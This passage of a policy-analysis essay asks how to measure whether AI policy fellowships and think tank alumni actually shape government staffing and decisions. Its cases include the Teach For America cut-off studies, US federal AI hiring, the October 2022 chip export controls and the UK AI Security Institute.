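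Some think tank staff also came from government. Theo Bearman led policy on AI regulation in the UK's science and technology department before he joined IAPS, according to Just Security's *Theo Bearman*. GovAI's *John Lidiard* describes a former UK government adviser who had helped with the AI Security Institute's tests for misuse. If either of them goes back, a count of alumni will include his return but not his earlier departure. A think tank that hired five officials and sent three back would have three placements, even though the government would have two fewer people than before.

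### Ways to separate training from selection

Programmes can estimate p0 most easily by asking former fellows what they would otherwise have done. One of ERA's 2023 fellows, for example, wrote that they very probably wouldn't have had their current job without the fellowship. That may be true, but people who enjoyed a programme tend to give it generous credit, and ERA, like Horizon, chose which comments to publish.

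Surveying more alumni doesn't fix this, because they can describe what happened to them but can't observe what would have happened without the fellowship. Davidovich and Washington (2026), in *IFN 2026 Impact Study*, worked with 23 fellowship programmes in many fields and reached 1,630 alumni and partners in 141 countries. Of the alumni who had faced barriers to the change they wanted to bring about, 86% said the fellowship had helped them deal with those barriers. But the study relied mostly on alumni's own accounts. Its main measure was how often two themes, such as peer learning and personal change, came up in the same passage, and Davidovich and Washington say that this doesn't test correlation or causation.

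It would help to ask every finalist, before the programme announces its decisions, how likely they think they are to be in government in three years if it turns them down. The programme could later compare the rejected finalists' predictions with what happened. If they had put their chances at 30% on average but only 15% had gone into government, the programme would have reason to doubt the successful finalists' predictions too.

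Another option is to follow the runners-up, who reached the final round and just missed a place. They probably resemble the fellows in ambition and ability far more than ordinary applicants do. Comparing the two groups will still tend to overstate the programme's effect, because the panel thought the runners-up were weaker and may have been right. Because the field has so many fellowships, a person whom IAPS rejects may also get into GovAI's programme instead. Comparing IAPS's fellows with its runners-up would then show the effect of getting into IAPS when GovAI's programme is also available, which is what a donor to IAPS needs to know, but it would understate the effect of AI policy fellowships as a whole.

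A lottery would be better than either. A programme with 30 places and 60 finalists it would be happy to accept could give ten places to the people it is surest about and draw the other 20 at random from the remaining 50. Only chance would separate the winners of the draw from the losers, so any later difference in their careers larger than chance would produce would come from the fellowship. Selection panels dislike this idea because they believe they can tell the 25th-best candidate from the 35th. They may be right, but they could test that belief too.

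If a programme is unwilling to admit people by lottery but scores its applicants, it can compare the careers of those just above the cut-off with those just below it, a method economists call a regression discontinuity design. With a cut-off of 70, an applicant who scored 70.1 is much like one who scored 69.9, except that only the first got in. If the two groups' careers then diverge sharply, and there's no other reason for a jump at exactly that score, the programme is the likely cause.

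### The Teach For America studies

Researchers have used a cut-off to study Teach For America, an American non-profit that recruits graduates to teach for two years in schools in low-income areas. It isn't a policy fellowship, but the arguments about its alumni resemble those about AI fellows. Teach For America hopes its alumni will reach positions of power and use them to change the education system. According to *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs about Education* (Conn, Lovison and Mo, 2022), critics worry that as alumni gain influence they'll spread one particular view of how to improve schools. Supporters of such programmes cite famous alumni as proof that the programmes work.

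In 2007 Teach For America began combining its interview marks into a single score, which made a cut-off study possible. Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, surveyed that year's interviewees about a year after the successful applicants had finished their two years of teaching. Interviewers didn't know where the cut-off would fall, so they couldn't adjust their marks to get a favoured applicant over it.

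Dobbie and Fryer first measured how much the chance of serving rose at the cut-off. It rose by about 36 percentage points rather than 100, because staff took a second look at borderline candidates and about a fifth of the people who got an offer declined it. They then measured how much the chance of a later career in education rose at the same cut-off, and divided that rise by the first because only some of the people just above the cut-off had served. They found that service made people 43.3 points more likely to work in education a year after it ended, and 36.5 points more likely to work in a school. The 43.3-point effect implies that applicants just above the cut-off were roughly 16 points more likely to work in education than those just below it.

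Those big effects are an estimate of p1 − p0 for a real programme, but they apply only to people near the cut-off. The best applicants might have gone into education anyway, or might have had so many other offers that Teach For America made even more difference to them.

The survey also had a low response rate. Only 31.2% of the 2007 applicants answered it, though the rate didn't jump at the cut-off, and a jump would have been the most damaging problem. Dobbie and Fryer couldn't separate the effect of Teach For America from the effect of being a teacher, but this matters less than it seems because most of the applicants wouldn't have taught otherwise. A study of Horizon would have the same difficulty separating the effect of Horizon's training from that of a year in Congress, though a donor might not care which of them produced the result.

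Dobbie and Fryer also looked at beliefs. Political views, such as whether people called themselves liberal, hardly changed. But alumni were 35.5 points more likely to believe that the gap in school achievement was a solvable problem, which is close to being the organisation's creed. (They may have felt some pressure to give the answer that reflected well on it.)

Mo and Conn (2018), in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, used the same kind of cut-off with many more people. They emailed 91,752 finalists from the 2007 to 2013 rounds, and 19,332 completed the survey. People who had served were more likely to think the American economic and political system was unfair, and to blame poverty on injustice rather than on the poor. They also showed less prejudice. Mo and Conn describe these effects as large and lasting.

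So a programme can change both where its alumni work and what they think about its subject. A three-month research fellowship in London may do neither, because two years in a classroom is a far stronger treatment and many people in the AI fellowships already cared about AI policy when they applied. These studies also don't address who would otherwise have filled the post. A school that hires a Teach For America alumnus would probably have hired another teacher instead.

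Dobbie and Fryer were not convinced by an easier comparison used by earlier researchers, between people who served and people who turned down an offer. Those who decline have usually found something they prefer, so their later careers differ for reasons unrelated to the programme. An AI fellowship that used its own decliners as a comparison group would have the same problem.

The published figures from CSET, GovAI and Horizon have no comparison group, and the small size of AI fellowships would limit what a good study could find. A lottery with about 30 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as 36.5 points at the usual level of statistical significance. It would need about 900 people in each group to detect the 5-point effect in the invented example, where 20% enter government instead of 15%. At 29 fellows a year, IAPS would take three decades to admit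 that many. A cut-off study would need even more people, because those far from the cut-off contribute little to the estimate.

A small study could still show whether a fellowship has a big effect on careers, as the more enthusiastic claims imply, and several programmes could pool their results to look for a smaller effect. If GovAI added the finalists it turned down to its alumni database, it would have a first estimate of p0.

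### What a usable placement report would disclose

An organisation could clear up most of the confusion without running a study at all. A placement report that outsiders could use would include:

- The full cohort. This means everyone who started, including people who dropped out, went to a company or stopped answering emails. IAPS did this for its 2024 class, and it's the reason that anyone can recount it.
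- Dates, both for the programme and for each post. A single start date would settle whether Adan's job came before the fellowship or after it.
- Previous government service. New entrants, people who returned and people who never left should have separate lines.
- Seniority, by grade or pay band.
- Person-years in post. Ten people who each spend a year in government and two who each stay for five years have both given it ten years of work, but a headcount makes the first group look five times as large.
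- Who employed and paid each person. It might be the agency, a contractor, the think tank or a sponsor. GovAI has also had fellows work on projects that the UK AI Security Institute proposed, which is work for a government body without being a government post.
- Other fellowships. If each organisation said how many of its placed alumni had also been through another programme, a donor who funds several of them would at least know how far the totals overlap.

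Some alumni work in intelligence or defence and can't be named, and others would prefer not to be. A table of totals wouldn't need their names, but categories with few people would need care, because an entry such as "one senior official, Ministry of Defence, 2026" may identify someone as surely as a name.

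## Is supplying skilled staff a benefit even if policy stays the same?

Some government work can improve or worsen without any change in policy. Shorr (2018), in *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, describes a technologist on a one-year fellowship in Congress who noticed in the first month that a federal agency had failed to make legally required updates to its privacy protections. The law stayed the same, but Congress, which oversees the agency, now had someone who could recognize the violation.

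The case for a talent pipeline is that governments buy, test and regulate AI systems and question the people who sell them, but have few staff who understand the technology. A competent hire will do this work better than an overstretched generalist, whether the hire thinks AI is dangerous or overrated. If that's right, a placement is the result the programme is meant to produce, and nobody needs to treat it as a proxy for influence.

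Remco Zwetsloot used this reasoning to explain why he started Horizon. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that while recruiting for CSET in 2019, he met many people who knew the technology well but had never worked in policy. Hiring them was risky, and it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. Someone later compared Horizon to a dating app because it introduces technical people and government offices that would like to work together but don't otherwise meet.

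Good advice sometimes changes a decision, and that is influence even if no donor or think tank chose the direction of the change. But the pipeline argument doesn't depend on such changes. It holds only if there is a shortage of skilled people and individual officials make a noticeable difference.

### How short of AI staff is the US government?

In October 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies to recruit AI specialists, in a campaign called the AI Talent Surge. Agencies had hired at least 172 people by the end of March 2024, according to the AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024). They planned at least 72 more hires by August and 500 more by September 2025, and said they needed over 350 beyond that. The surge brought in around 250 people in its first year, according to *US Tech Force*, an analysis by the legal research institute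 LawAI.

Agencies reported these numbers themselves and counted "AI-enabling" staff, who could be lawyers, programme managers or recruiters. The totals exclude the Defense Department, which planned over 9,000 such hires by 2025. Differences in how the department and other agencies define an AI job probably explain much of this wide gap.

Applicants weren't scarce. Applications for AI posts in the surge's recruitment programmes rose by an average of 288% in the month after Biden's order. *Government AI Hire, Use, Buy (HUB) Roundtable Series* (Hague, Oxenstierna and Oschinski, 2025) summarises a CSET roundtable in August 2024, where participants agreed that the main problem was slow hiring, which led many candidates to give up. They also said that agencies often moved people hired to build AI tools onto general IT work. One participant guessed that agencies were unaware of 20% of the AI talent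 they already had.

Part of the shortage comes from how agencies hire and use people. A sponsored fellowship can bypass slow hiring, but it can't stop an agency from assigning a machine learning specialist to fix databases.

IAPS looked more narrowly at people who could help in a national security crisis involving AI. For *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), it interviewed officials and outside experts and concluded that most of this expertise is outside government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, had slightly over 20 staff, while the leading AI companies employed hundreds of safety and security researchers. Even the faster hiring routes, including IPA assignments, routinely took three to six months. IAPS covered only US citizens and called its picture of the experts outside government a best guess, because no full list exists.

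CSET and IAPS both train people for government, so a finding that the government needs more trained people serves their interests. But others without a fellowship to promote have reached a similar conclusion. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump, notes that federal pay tops out at around $250,000, a fraction of what industry offers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that of more than 56,000 federal technical job listings since 2016, just over 1,600 mentioned AI. In 2024, 318 listings did, about 8% of that year's technical listings. From the start of 2025 to the spring of 2026, the government posted only 160 listings for full-time roles that explicitly required AI expertise.

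The federal government was cutting staff in 2025. Nearly 378,000 employees left that year and about 127,000 joined, according to *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) from GAO, which audits agencies for Congress. Nextgov/FCW's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026) reports that 19,519 people left federal technology jobs between 20 January and the end of the year. The net loss was 17,228, so agencies hired roughly one technologist for every eight or nine who left.

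Most of those people worked in general IT, but AI work suffered too. The IRS lost about 40% of its IT staff (Government Executive, *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds*, 2026). Its losses included 63 people from its research and analytics unit, and GAO found that it had no strategy for filling its AI skills gaps (CDO Magazine, *GAO Warns IRS Lacks AI Talent and Strategy Amid Staff Cuts*, 2026). In October 2026, an IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop when using AI (Will, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, 2026).

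The same administration is now recruiting. *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (Robles, 2026) quotes Scott Kupor, the director of the federal personnel office, as saying in July 2026, "This government has starved for talent." Kupor's office runs the Tech Force, which hires early-career technologists for two years. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that the program had about 500 engineers at work by 17 November 2026, half its goal of 1,000 for the first cohort. Those 500 engineers equal about 3% of the previous year's net loss.

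Horizon's 2026 class of 35 is too small to do much about a shortfall of 17,000 technologists, but it is large compared with CAISI's staff of about 20. If fellowships relieve a shortage, it is the much smaller shortage of people who understand advanced AI, in offices where one or two specialists can double the staff's expertise.

### How much difference does one official make?

The best evidence comes from Russian public procurement, a setting far from AI policy. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) covers 16 million purchases by public bodies, including schools, hospitals and ministries. It focuses on ordinary goods, for which a procurement officer's job is simply to get the lowest price the rules allow.

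They used the text of the contracts to sort purchases into narrow groups, so that they were comparing prices for the same thing. They then separated the officer's effect from the organisation's. In outline, their model is:

price paid = item bought + officer's effect + organisation's effect + everything else

They could estimate the two effects separately because many organisations worked with several officers, and many officers with several organisations. If a hospital starts paying less when it switches to an officer who also gets low prices elsewhere, the officer is probably the reason. Prices fell sharply after switches like this and rose when organisations switched to less effective officers.

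Officers and organisations together explained 39% of the variation in prices, with individual officers accounting for roughly half of that. Bringing the worst quarter of buyers up to the 75th percentile would have cut spending by about 12%, or $10 billion a year. The buyers who paid less also tended to do better on measures such as delays and cost overruns, so they don't seem to have saved money by accepting worse service.

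Best and colleagues also tested whether a policy's effect depended on which officials applied it. Under a Russian rule that favoured domestic manufacturers, a winning bidder who supplied foreign goods received only 85% of the bid. The rule saved 12% when the least effective quarter of officials applied it, but 0.7% when the most effective quarter did. Less effective officials had attracted few bidders before, and the rule drew in local firms. The policy's effect therefore depended heavily on who carried it out, although the less effective officials gained more from it.

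The procurement findings support the general claim that how well governments perform depends on who works for them, but the numbers don't apply to policy advice. Best and colleagues chose procurement because it has a measurable result that everyone wants, a low price. A memo on AI regulation has no equivalent measure, and a minister may ignore a good one. Advisers' effects might vary less than those of procurement officers, because colleagues check advisers' work, or they might vary more, because advisers have more room for judgement.

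The study also doesn't show that technical training makes an official effective. Best and colleagues cite separate work by Decarolis and others, which found that officials' competence had large effects, but that work was also about procurement. Best and colleagues found that the organisation mattered about as much as the officer, so a good hire may not make up for a badly run agency.

Some AI work depends so completely on specialists that small differences between candidates matter less. *Our 2025 year in review*, by the director of the UK AI Security Institute (Beaumont, 2025), reports that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models by December 2025. Its work with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks found dozens of vulnerabilities. A department of generalists couldn't have done this, which is a reason to have the institute but doesn't justify any particular fellowship.

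### What evaluations of similar fellowships have measured

TechCongress has placed technologists in congressional offices since 2016, on the theory that offices will create their own technology posts after seeing what a technologist can do. Shorr's evaluation of the program drew on interviews with ten fellows and seven of their supervisors.

Seven of the fellows had worked on letters from members of Congress to agencies or companies, six had staffed hearings, and only two had worked on bills. Fellows and supervisors both said the fellows were particularly useful in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors because they could tell when a technical claim was wrong. One senior manager said their fellow "just made us so much faster".

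The project had no comparison group, and Shorr wrote that it didn't probe for weaknesses as a typical evaluation would. The interviewees also had reasons to speak well of the programme, since half of the fellows were still in it. The interviews give a good idea of what a technologist does in Congress, but not of how much better an office works with one.

The most persuasive finding is that two of the five former fellows in the sample had become permanent staff, one for Senator Ron Wyden and one for Senator Brian Schatz. An office has a limited budget, so hiring a former fellow is stronger evidence that it values that person's work than praising them to an evaluator.

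Two other fellows' accounts make it harder to treat skill and influence as separate. One credited their success in Congress to being "an activist more than a technologist". The second phoned other offices to argue against technology proposals they thought misguided, and sometimes succeeded. Those calls may have prevented some bad bills, but a programme can't describe them as neutral technical help.

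The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in government since 1973. It counts 4,152 alumni and reports that 88% made lasting professional connections and 76% continued to advocate for specific policies. Neither percentage shows whether the offices that hosted them worked better. The 76% also suggests that many people who enter government as experts later use what they learn there to argue for particular policies.

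A stronger test would compare offices that have a fellow with offices that don't. If 40 offices want a fellow and only 20 can have one, the programme could choose the 20 by lottery, then ask outside experts to grade the briefings and hearing questions from all 40 without telling them which offices had a fellow. This would measure competence directly, and nobody would have to decide which policies are right.

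### Could a talent pipeline do harm?

A fellowship that brings an expert into government takes that person away from other work. The public probably benefits when someone moves from an AI company with hundreds of safety researchers to a government team of 20. The benefit is less clear if the person leaves a small non-profit that was already testing models, or moves from one short-staffed agency to another. In this respect, Zwetsloot's technical applicants with no route into policy are a better choice than someone who already advises officials from a think tank.

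Free staff may also let the government put off paying for its own. A Senate office that can get a new fellow every year or two has less reason to create a permanent AI post. Zwetsloot partly agrees, telling The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are "not a long-term solution by themselves" and that government needs the capacity in-house.

Across the whole government the worry looks overstated, because a few dozen fellows a year can't take much pressure off federal pay scales. Within a single office it's more serious. The two TechCongress hires show that a fellowship can lead to a permanent job, but they don't show how often an office just asks for another fellow. Programmes could find out by checking, two years after each fellowship, whether the host pays for an AI specialist itself. (Whether outside groups should pay people who work in government at all is a separate dispute.)

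A pipeline may also favour one outlook unintentionally. People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI are more likely than others to apply for an AI policy fellowship, and alumni tend to tell like-minded friends about it. Each fellow may be a better hire than the alternative, but a government that recruits most of its AI specialists this way could end up well informed about some risks and badly informed about others. That would weaken the claim that a hire's views don't matter, even if it fell well short of capture.

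Zwetsloot replies that Horizon looks for a variety of perspectives, and that some people who have worked at big AI companies are quite critical of them. But Horizon can only choose from the people who apply. Host offices provide a check, because they choose whom to take. Three of the seven supervisors in the TechCongress evaluation worked for Republicans and four for Democrats, and they presumably wouldn't all have wanted the same kind of fellow.

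The benefit also depends on where an office would get technical advice without a fellow. If it would otherwise rely on a company's lobbyist, a fellow with strong views about AI risk may still widen the range of opinion the office hears. An anonymous survey asking fellows, rejected finalists and other AI specialists which risks matter most would show how far the fellows' views differ from those of the people government might otherwise have hired.

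## Do former think tank staff change what governments decide?

Former think tank staff could change what a government decides in at least four ways:

- They can bring a specific proposal. An official who has spent two years working out which machines a chip factory can't do without will have a plan ready when someone asks for one.
- They may know whom to call. If four departments have to agree to a policy, it helps to know who in each of them can say yes.
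- They can get a subject discussed. Senior officials have time for only a few problems, and the people who brief them have some say in which ones.
- They can hire people they used to work with. Matheny brought Ben Buchanan from CSET to the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

All of this can also happen without any influence. Officials may adopt an alumnus's proposal because most people in the field already supported it, and a former colleague may be the best person for the job.

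### How process tracing works

Lotteries and cut-offs can help researchers compare hundreds of careers, but a government makes a particular decision only once. To explain a single event, political scientists use process tracing. They set out the suspected causes and rival explanations step by step, work out what evidence each step should have left, and check whether that evidence exists.

A hoop test is one that a true explanation has to pass. For example, a think tank's paper can only have led to a policy if it came out before the decision. But an earlier date proves very little, because almost every policy idea has been proposed in Washington at some point.

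An explanation is very unlikely to pass a smoking-gun test unless it is true. Suppose a minister wrote that she opposed a policy, then wrote a month later that an adviser's paper had changed her mind. That would come close to proving that the adviser influenced her. The absence of such a note would be only weak evidence against it, because people do most of their persuading in conversation.

The difference between the tests comes from a simple rule of probability:

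odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the explanation is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

In an invented example, an older paper is certain to exist if the explanation is true and 80% likely to exist if it's false, so finding one raises the odds that the explanation is true by only a quarter. A note like the minister's has a 10% chance of turning up if the explanation is true and a 0.5% chance if it's false, so finding one multiplies the odds by 20. Failing to find one lowers them by only about a tenth.

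### The chip export controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making advanced chips. Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra, Saif Khan and Matheny, all from CSET, worked at the White House while the administration prepared the rule. Matheny left a few months before it came out.

Khan's ideas are the easiest to trace because he had published them in detail. He was a technology lawyer before he joined CSET in 2019 and became a specialist in semiconductor supply chains there. So CSET probably did much to create his expertise, more than most fellowships do for their alumni. He then went on loan to the National Security Council, where he was director for technology and national security, according to IFP's *Saif Khan*.

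In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) noted that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held over 90% of the world market for chipmaking equipment. If all three refused to sell China the tools for advanced chips, China would have to keep importing the chips. Khan and Flynn estimated that this refusal would cut China's share of world chipmaking capacity, adjusted for quality, from 3% to 0.2%. Democracies could then refuse to supply chips to the Chinese military or surveillance agencies while still selling them to ordinary businesses.

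*Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) turned the idea into a list of options, with a chart showing which to try first and what to do if an ally refused to join.

Most of the dates below come from two long accounts by journalists. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* draws on more than ten interviews with former officials and policy experts.

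- 2019: The Trump administration put the Chinese company Huawei on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, so that it needed a licence to get American technology. The Dutch government decided not to renew a licence for ASML, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, to ship them to China.
- February 2020: Chhabra co-wrote a report recommending that the United States and its allies coordinate the terms on which they export leading AI chips.
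- April 2020: Khan and Flynn published their paper.
- 2020: The Trump administration used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei. This rule lets the United States control goods made abroad if their makers use American technology. The administration also put SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, on the Entity List.
- Winter of 2020–21: Members of Biden's incoming team began work on controls for chipmaking equipment before he took office. Khan's second paper came out in January.
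- March 2021: The National Security Commission on AI published its final report, which recommended equipment controls.
- Early 2022: By this time, Biden had approved the new controls.
- Spring 2022: Alan Estevez took charge of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that writes export rules.
- August 2022: China held large military exercises around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited the island. Later that month, officials told Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The news became public on 1 September, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022).
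- 7 October 2022: The bureau issued the full rule.
- January 2023: Japan and the Netherlands agreed to impose equipment controls of their own.

### How closely did the rule follow Khan's papers?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) sets out equipment controls that closely resemble Khan's proposals. The chip controls in the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) do not closely resemble them. In the table, a "presumption of denial" means that officials will normally refuse a licence. Chipmakers label each generation of technology in nanometres (nm), and smaller numbers mean more advanced technology.

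| Subject | Khan's proposals | The October 2022 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment for advanced Chinese-owned factories | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for foreign-owned factories in China | Exemptions, on conditions | Decisions case by case |
| Cut-off for logic chips | 45 nm in 2020; a choice of 45, 28, 16 or 5 nm in 2021 | 16 or 14 nm and below |
| Allies | Act together or not at all | The United States acted first |
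| Advanced AI chips for civilian buyers | Keep selling, with narrow exceptions | Presumption of denial |

Even the match on equipment isn't evidence of CSET's influence alone. Van Gerven reported at the time, in *US report recommends sinking more ASML exports to China*, that the AI commission had recommended a presumption of denial for tools that could make chips at 16 nm and below. The final cut-off is therefore closer to the commission's advice than to Khan and Flynn's original 45 nm. In a later paper, Khan gave a practical reason for choosing 16 nm: the narrower control would cost equipment makers much less. He put China's 2021 market for equipment at that level at $1.1 billion, against $9.6 billion at 45 nm.

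But the commission wasn't independent of CSET either. Matheny was one of its members, and CSET says its semiconductor research contributed to the final report. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, also joined the administration. So the equipment proposal had at least two routes into government, and some of the same people were involved in both.

Khan opposed broad controls on chips, warning that they "could severely and irreparably harm the U.S. semiconductor industry" because American chipmakers earned so much in China. In a separate box on AI governance, however, he suggested that the United States could use the foreign direct product rule to control AI chips, on its own if necessary. He wanted sellers to report their buyers first, followed by restrictions on buyers who used AI unsafely, unethically or for military purposes. The October rule instead set a presumption of denial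 for all of China.

The bureau did use the tool Khan had suggested, creating two new foreign direct product rules. But the Trump administration had used it against Huawei before Khan's second paper, which cites that case as proof that the tool worked. Its use in the October rule is therefore weak evidence of CSET's influence.

The government went against CSET's advice on working with allies. CSET wrote at the end of 2021 that a multilateral approach was "the only way to create effective controls in this area". The White House spent months negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands, then acted without them. The bureau described its new chip control as unilateral and said it would replace that control if an international export control group adopted one.

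Estevez explained the decision that month by saying the United States wanted to show its allies that it had "skin in the game". Khan had used the same phrase in his 2021 paper, where he argued that controlling American equipment would encourage the Dutch and Japanese to control theirs. The shared phrase is weak evidence of Khan's influence, because it's a very common expression and Khan was describing controls that all the countries would impose together.

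According to WIRED, the plan changed because some officials decided that keeping China dependent on American chips was no longer enough, since Chinese companies could buy the best ones and train powerful AI systems with them. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) described the rule as an attempt to settle a long debate over whether to damage China's capabilities now or keep leverage over it for later. Khan's papers were mostly about keeping that leverage, much of which the administration used up with the chip ban.

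### Did the CSET alumni make the difference?

The claim that CSET's alumni shaped the controls passes the obvious hoop tests, meaning it meets conditions that must hold if it is true. The alumni published their ideas well before Biden approved the policy, and they had government posts in 2021. Work on the equipment controls also began long before the Taiwan crisis, so the crisis can't have been the original cause. It may have affected the timing, since a former official told The Wire China that the Chinese exercises "clarified" the need to act quickly.

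The best evidence that the alumni mattered is Estevez's account to WIRED. He ran the Commerce Department bureau that would issue the rule, and he said that soon after he started, Chhabra and Matheny, both former CSET staff, told him over breakfast that they were planning something big and would need his help. This suggests that the policy did not come out of Commerce's normal work.

Former officials told both publications that Chhabra was central to getting the policy through. According to ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he was the council's coordinator for technology and national security, so he had far more room to act than most alumni do. He had to get the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments to cooperate. Estevez recalled that the White House wanted to restrict more items than Commerce did and that he and Chhabra "argued all the time", though not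 about the general direction.

That makes it very likely that Chhabra affected the policy. It's less clear how differently another person in that job would have acted, since they would also have worked for Biden and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Sullivan backed the controls, and *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) calls him an architect of them. Biden told his staff to keep the controls narrow, but to "go for the jugular" on competition with China more generally.

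The Wire China reports that the CSET alumni were told to start on equipment controls during the transition, so somebody senior already wanted the policy. The new administration may have hired Chhabra and Khan partly because it liked what they had written. In that case, CSET's influence came through its publications, and the placements were a result of it. Or the administration may have wanted controls anyway and looked for people who knew how to write them, in which case CSET's contribution was to supply skilled staff.

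Some of the pressure for controls had nothing to do with CSET. The Trump administration had already shown that the legal tools worked, and Republicans in Congress wanted Biden to go further than he did. Some officials told WIRED that AI wasn't their main worry. They pointed to reports that a Chinese company might have used American software to design chips for a supercomputer that helped develop hypersonic missiles. The bureau focused its explanation on military modernisation, weapons of mass destruction and surveillance, which are also the kinds of reasons export control law calls for.

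The United States would probably have tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment even if CSET had never existed. The ban on AI chips seems less likely without people who had spent years thinking about AI. It came nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few senior officials had reason to consider graphics processors strategically important. Several former officials told WIRED that they had been thinking about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at every intellectual task. If CSET's alumni made a large difference, it was probably to the chip ban, which was also where the government departed furthest from Khan's published advice.

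Who worked in the White House still mattered after the first rule. In 2023, Commerce proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip roughly equal to the A800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. The White House and the other three departments refused. But White House staff often take a harder line on security than a department that is supposed to promote trade, so this dispute doesn't isolate the effect of having CSET alumni in the White House.

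Nearly all of this evidence comes from what former officials said about three years later, when the second Trump administration was loosening some of the controls and the officials had good reason to defend their work. Early drafts of the rule would be better evidence. Khan's paper lists machines that he thought China couldn't replace, such as atomic layer etching tools and advanced ion implanters. If the first White House draft contained the same list, including its odd choices and mistakes, the match would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

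### Jade Leung and the UK AI Security Institute

Jade Leung has held more senior posts than Khan, but it's harder to connect her to a particular decision. She worked at GovAI and then OpenAI before joining the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) in October 2023. By May 2024 she was its chief technology officer, according to the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), and she later became the prime minister's AI adviser as well.

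She can't have caused the government to set up the team that became the institute, because the team's chair, Ian Hogarth, had started work in June 2023, four months before she arrived. He wrote that the science and technology department had one AI researcher at the time, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who was advising the secretary of state. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers.

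Leung could have had a large effect on what these people did. After she joined, the institute published its approach to testing AI models, tested some of them for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and chemistry, and released Inspect, free software that anyone can use to run similar tests. A chief technology officer would normally have a say in these decisions. But the institute also had three research directors, Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal, and the progress report doesn't attribute any of the decisions to one person.

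The institute's work is harder still to connect to GovAI, though the two organisations share several interests. In 2025, for example, GovAI proposed a standard called STREAM for how AI companies should report tests for chemical and biological dangers. But the institute was already running such tests in April 2024, so it can't have got the idea from STREAM. The institute may also have influenced GovAI, whose fellows have worked on projects that the institute proposed.

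Leung also worked at OpenAI. If she brought a particular approach to safety testing into government, she might have learned it at GovAI, at OpenAI or from the many other people working on the subject. Anyone measuring GovAI's impact by a list of its alumni would credit all of it to GovAI.

GovAI seems to have good access to Leung and her colleagues. In November 2025, Leung and Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, both spoke at an event in GovAI's London office. Such access may help GovAI's researchers learn what the government wants to know, and perhaps get officials to listen to their ideas, but it doesn't show that the researchers changed a government decision.

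A better test would compare the government's plans from the summer of 2023, before Leung arrived, with the approach the institute published the following February. If the published approach included a feature that the earlier plans lacked and a GovAI paper had already described, Leung would be a likely link. Researchers would still have to consider Hogarth and the research directors, some of whom may have had the same idea. Her advice to the prime minister will be even harder to trace, because such advice is usually private and officials can keep the files closed for decades.

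The lack of evidence is therefore a poor reason to conclude that Leung had little influence. She may well have had more than anyone from CSET, but the case for that rests on her job titles, which show how much power she had but not how she used it.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

A think tank can also affect policy from outside government. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order on AI that required companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and how they had tested them. The Washington Examiner reported that Matheny, by then the head of RAND, had told staff at an internal meeting earlier that month that RAND's analyses "informed new export controls and a key executive action". He expected the White House to issue the order the following week.

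Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had pushed for the reporting requirements. It cited a recording of the meeting and an AI researcher who knew about the drafting.

Matheny used a cautious word, "informed", which could mean that RAND wrote a section of the order or that an official read one of its papers and ignored most of it. As a chief executive speaking to staff, he also had a reason to tell them that their work matters. But he wasn't trying to impress the public, and he would have looked foolish a week later if the order had contained nothing like RAND's work.

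The order's technical details allow a more precise test of RAND's influence. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that determined how many companies had to report. A RAND memo to the White House that proposed and justified this figure before anyone else suggested it would be nearly conclusive evidence that RAND influenced the threshold. The memo would be much weaker evidence if officials and AI companies were already discussing the figure.

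RAND could give this advice without any of its staff taking a government job, so a count of its alumni would miss it. But Matheny's former colleagues may have helped. He had worked at the White House until the previous year, and Buchanan, who had been at CSET with him, was still advising on AI there. Matheny would have known whom to call, and Buchanan would have known him well enough to judge whether to trust him. The case therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of outside advice from that of placements.

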